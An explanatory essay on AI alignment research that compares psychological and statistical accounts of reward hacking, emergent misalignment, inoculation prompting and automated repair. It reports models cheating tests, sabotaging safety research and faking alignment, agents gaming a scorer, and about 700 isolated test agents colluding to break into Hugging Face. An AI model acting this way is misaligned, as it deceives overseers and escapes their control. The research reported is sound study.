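Suppose that 1 in 100 of a model's attempts solves a programming problem, 1 in 10,000 cheats, and both kinds pass the tests. About 99% of the passing attempts are honest, so the tests are a good measure. If the problem is so hard that only 1 attempt in a million solves it, and 1 in 10,000 still cheats, about 99% of the passing attempts are cheats. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever passed, so it mostly teaches the model to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise argues that a flawed reward and enough optimisation can by themselves produce reward hacking in models that otherwise behave well.

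Patching each flaw may not end the problem. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) compares patching to financial regulation, where firms respond to a new rule by moving their business to whatever the rule doesn't cover.

In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell gave his own version of the law, warning that the more officials base decisions on a number, such as pupils' test scores, the more they corrupt both the number and the thing it measures. So psychology did predict reward hacking, but economics predicted it equally well. AI safety researchers had also listed reward hacking as a problem by 2016, so it is a poor example of neglect.

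### From bad code to bank robbery

Goodhart's law doesn't explain why a model that learns one bad habit would acquire others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and those researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising.

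Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, and it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

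Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, although it gives a model scores rather than bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that the model already had some representation of a bad character. They looked for it with a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, and found one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

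In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that reward hacking can spread in this way. They trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that were open to cheating. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and faked agreement with their training. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a milder effect. A model they trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

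### Cheating with permission

Anthropic's researchers prevented most of the spread by changing the instructions to say that reward hacking was acceptable during training. The models still cheated, but they didn't become broadly misaligned. Betley's team had similarly found that training on the same insecure code did not make the model malicious if the user asked for it for a computer security class. AI researchers call the deliberate use of this effect inoculation prompting.

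Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3, on 103 programming problems whose tests contained errors, so an honest solution would fail. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat. When the instructions described cheating as "aligned behavior in this case", the model cheated just as much but was about as well behaved elsewhere as models that had never cheated. However, a team at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

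The framing result resembles a finding in social psychology. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students an hour of dull tasks, then paid them to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Students who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who received $20. Daryl Bem explained this by proposing that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour. The $20 gave students an obvious reason to lie, while those paid $1 may have concluded that the tasks weren't so bad. Similarly, permission to cheat could give a model a reason for cheating that implies nothing else about its character. Anthropic's own comparison was to Edmund in *King Lear*, who resents being called base and goes on to behave basely.

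A psychologist could therefore have predicted the framing result, though nobody seems to have done so before the experiments.

### Self-concept or statistics

The statistics of text predict the same result without assuming that a model has any concept of itself. What comes next in a text depends on who is writing it. Suppose a language model starts with a 1% probability that the writer is malicious, and malicious writers hide security holes in their code 50 times as often as honest ones. By Bayes' rule,

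new odds = old odds × 50

After one example, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 1:2, a probability of 34%. After a second, the probability is 96%. But if the user asked for insecure code for a class, honest writers would supply it as often as malicious ones, so the multiplier would be 1 and the probability would stay at 1%. Training can push a network in the same direction, though it isn't literally this calculation.

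Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch an even simpler account, in which training changes a model only as far as its behaviour falls short of what the training rewards. In simplified form,

change in ordinary behaviour = k × (rewarded level − level under the training instructions)

where k is how well the change carries over to ordinary use. Suppose training rewards cheating every time, and the model cheats 10% of the time by default but 80% of the time with permission. Without permission, training has to add 90 percentage points of cheating. With it, training adds only 20, so there is less to carry over. The account implies that instructions which produce more of the bad behaviour beforehand should protect better, and this is what the experiments found.

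Some results favour the statistical explanation over the human one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the sources of persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fictional villains tend to be more consistently bad than real people. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that dishonesty in one situation only weakly predicted dishonesty in another. An AI researcher who relied on that study would have expected misalignment to spread less than Betley found.

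Vetter and colleagues found that models did not reliably become misaligned when trained on documents about villains, but did when trained on the same content in question-and-answer form. The bad behaviour apparently has to appear in the assistant's own replies, which suggests that how a model represents the assistant matters.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, tested this idea most directly. They asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Nearly all could also no longer tell their own summaries of news articles from another model's. Teaching GPT-4.1 to recognise its own summaries before the harmful training reduced all four measures of misalignment, while lessons in medicine, finance or general knowledge improved some measures and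 worsened others. The results were less consistent in other models. Tagade and colleagues conclude that harmful training breaks up a model's normal character rather than giving it a coherent evil one. One of their harmful datasets only expressed unpopular tastes in art, and its effect is hard to explain as the model concluding that it is evil.

A further experiment by Jose and Stastny counts against a close human parallel. Before teaching a model to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to express this view, applied it to related questions and defended it in debate. A person who sincerely thought cheating was harmless would have little reason to feel corrupted by it. But after the model learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than cheating models that had never read the documents. The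 documents were a tiny part of what the model had read, so more of them might have reduced the misalignment.

So psychology suggests a useful analogy, but the statistics of text explain more of the results with fewer assumptions. The two accounts overlap, because a model learns what characters are like from text by and about people.

### Ten failures and their repair

Other failures can be compared in the same way. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes attempts to repair ten failures. The table lists each one with some relevant knowledge about people and a rival explanation.

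| Failure | Knowledge about people | Explanation without psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | People like agreement | Training strengthens whatever raters reward |
| Concealing uncertainty | People trust confident speakers | Many tests give no credit for "I don't know" |
| Hallucination (unsupported claims) | Some patients with memory damage invent events | Plausible text is easier to learn than true text |
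| Social bias | People stereotype by sex and race | Models copy associations in their training text |
| Deception | People lie under pressure | Training may reward the expected answer over the true one |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | Flattery and role play can loosen people's rules | Safety training covers few of the possible disguises |
| Prompt injection (obeying orders hidden in data) | Little that applies | Orders and data reach the model as one stream of text |
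| Privacy violation | What people may share depends on whom they tell | Text rarely states who may know what |
| Power seeking | Primates compete for dominance | Resources help with almost any goal |
| Reward hacking | Campbell's warning | Goodhart's law |

Psychologists know something relevant to most of these failures, but their knowledge is never the only basis for predicting one. For prompt injection, an AI company would have done better to ask a security engineer than a psychologist, because attackers had been hiding commands in data sent to websites since the 1990s. Evolutionary psychology bears directly only on power seeking, where its main contribution is Pinker and Tooby's warning not to expect primate motives in a machine.

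Chen and colleagues gave the job of repair to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

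share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, and the best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced AI safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the researchers. But each researcher had at most eight hours per idea and no chance to revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of many attempts than about who has better ideas.

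The repairs mostly used ordinary machine learning. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 56% trained the model on examples of good answers and 28% on pairs of better and worse answers. Most also included something to preserve the model's general abilities. The most successful method for reducing sycophancy altered the internal activity of a copy of the model to make the copy less sycophantic, then trained the original model to imitate it.

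The winning method for reducing deception trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agents also made pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model learned to correct false statements without contradicting everything. The best human idea was similar and listed kinds of pressure such as claimed consensus, prior commitment and emotional stakes. Social psychologists have studied all of these for decades, but neither proposal cited a psychologist.

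Social science did contribute to some of the tests. One test of racial bias draws on a 2004 field experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar CVs under names common among white or black Americans. The study that used these tests shows that engineers can repair known failures without much psychology. But it included no competing repairs by psychologists, so it can't show whether theirs would have been better.

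Goodhart's law also applied to the repairs. When the agents optimized for a single test of prompt injection, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on another, and it made the model worse on a third. The monitors also caught 39 attempts to cheat, mostly by agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

Fixing a failure also requires a test that can detect it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research may contain errors that neither people nor machines notice when it addresses problems whose solutions nobody can check reliably. Knowledge of human judgement might help more with these problems, because people would have to decide whether the research was sound.

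### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

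The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains that the agents found a way to cheat throughout the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. This is reward hacking on a much larger scale, and Goodhart's law can explain it without assuming that the agents were hostile towards Hugging Face. The evidence about motive is imperfect, though, because 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

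Better containment would have been more reliable protection. If the agents had been unable to reach one another or outside systems, the break-in would have failed whatever their motives. A social psychologist might have warned that members of a group can encourage one another to break rules, but studies of human groups are weak evidence about hundreds of copies of one model. OpenAI also didn't need social psychology to see the risk of letting agents communicate when they were supposed to work alone.

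However, containment leaves the tendency to cheat in place and has to work every time. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. A behaviourist would ask similar questions about a badly behaved animal. Answering them for an AI system would require its training records rather than a theory of how human motives evolved.

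### Testing a model like a person

Psychologists may be more useful for testing models than for explaining them, because they have long studied subjects who describe themselves inaccurately. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. When he later wrote to these businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90% of those that replied said no. Researchers have since learned to measure what people do separately from what they say.

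The same caution applies to models. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves became worse as their behaviour did, and improved when further training repaired the behaviour. Asking a model about itself can therefore be an easy way to get warning of a problem. But a deceptive model could lie, and even an honest answer may miss a problem. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 still gave normal answers when Tagade and colleagues asked who it was, but it could no longer recognise its own writing.

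Changing one feature at a time can expose raters' biases, and it can also show when a model misbehaves. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper on the same method, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that inoculated models rarely misbehaved under normal instructions but did so easily when told "You are evil". The models also showed some misbehaviour when told that they wrote insecure code. A developer who tested only the normal instructions would have missed this.

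Experimental psychologists are also used to deciding what counts as an independent result. A developer who asks one model the same question 1,000 times doesn't get 1,000 independent results, because an accident of training could affect every answer. Jose and Stastny therefore also compared whole training runs. Each of the four runs with the artificial documents ended more misaligned than any of the five without them. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and this division is the most extreme, so p = 1/126, or about 0.008.

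Tests designed for people can mislead developers who give them to a model without checking what its answers mean. A personality questionnaire is useful because studies have linked people's answers to their behaviour, but those links may not hold for a model. A model can also play many different characters when it answers, and its training data may include the questionnaire and its scoring guide.

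Human participants sometimes guess what an experiment is about and adjust their behaviour to fit, a problem the psychologist Martin Orne described in 1962. Models can do the same. In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that made a model more likely to detect that it was being tested, since such a model might behave well only during tests. Standard personality questionnaires are also a poor choice because they are among the easiest tests to recognise.
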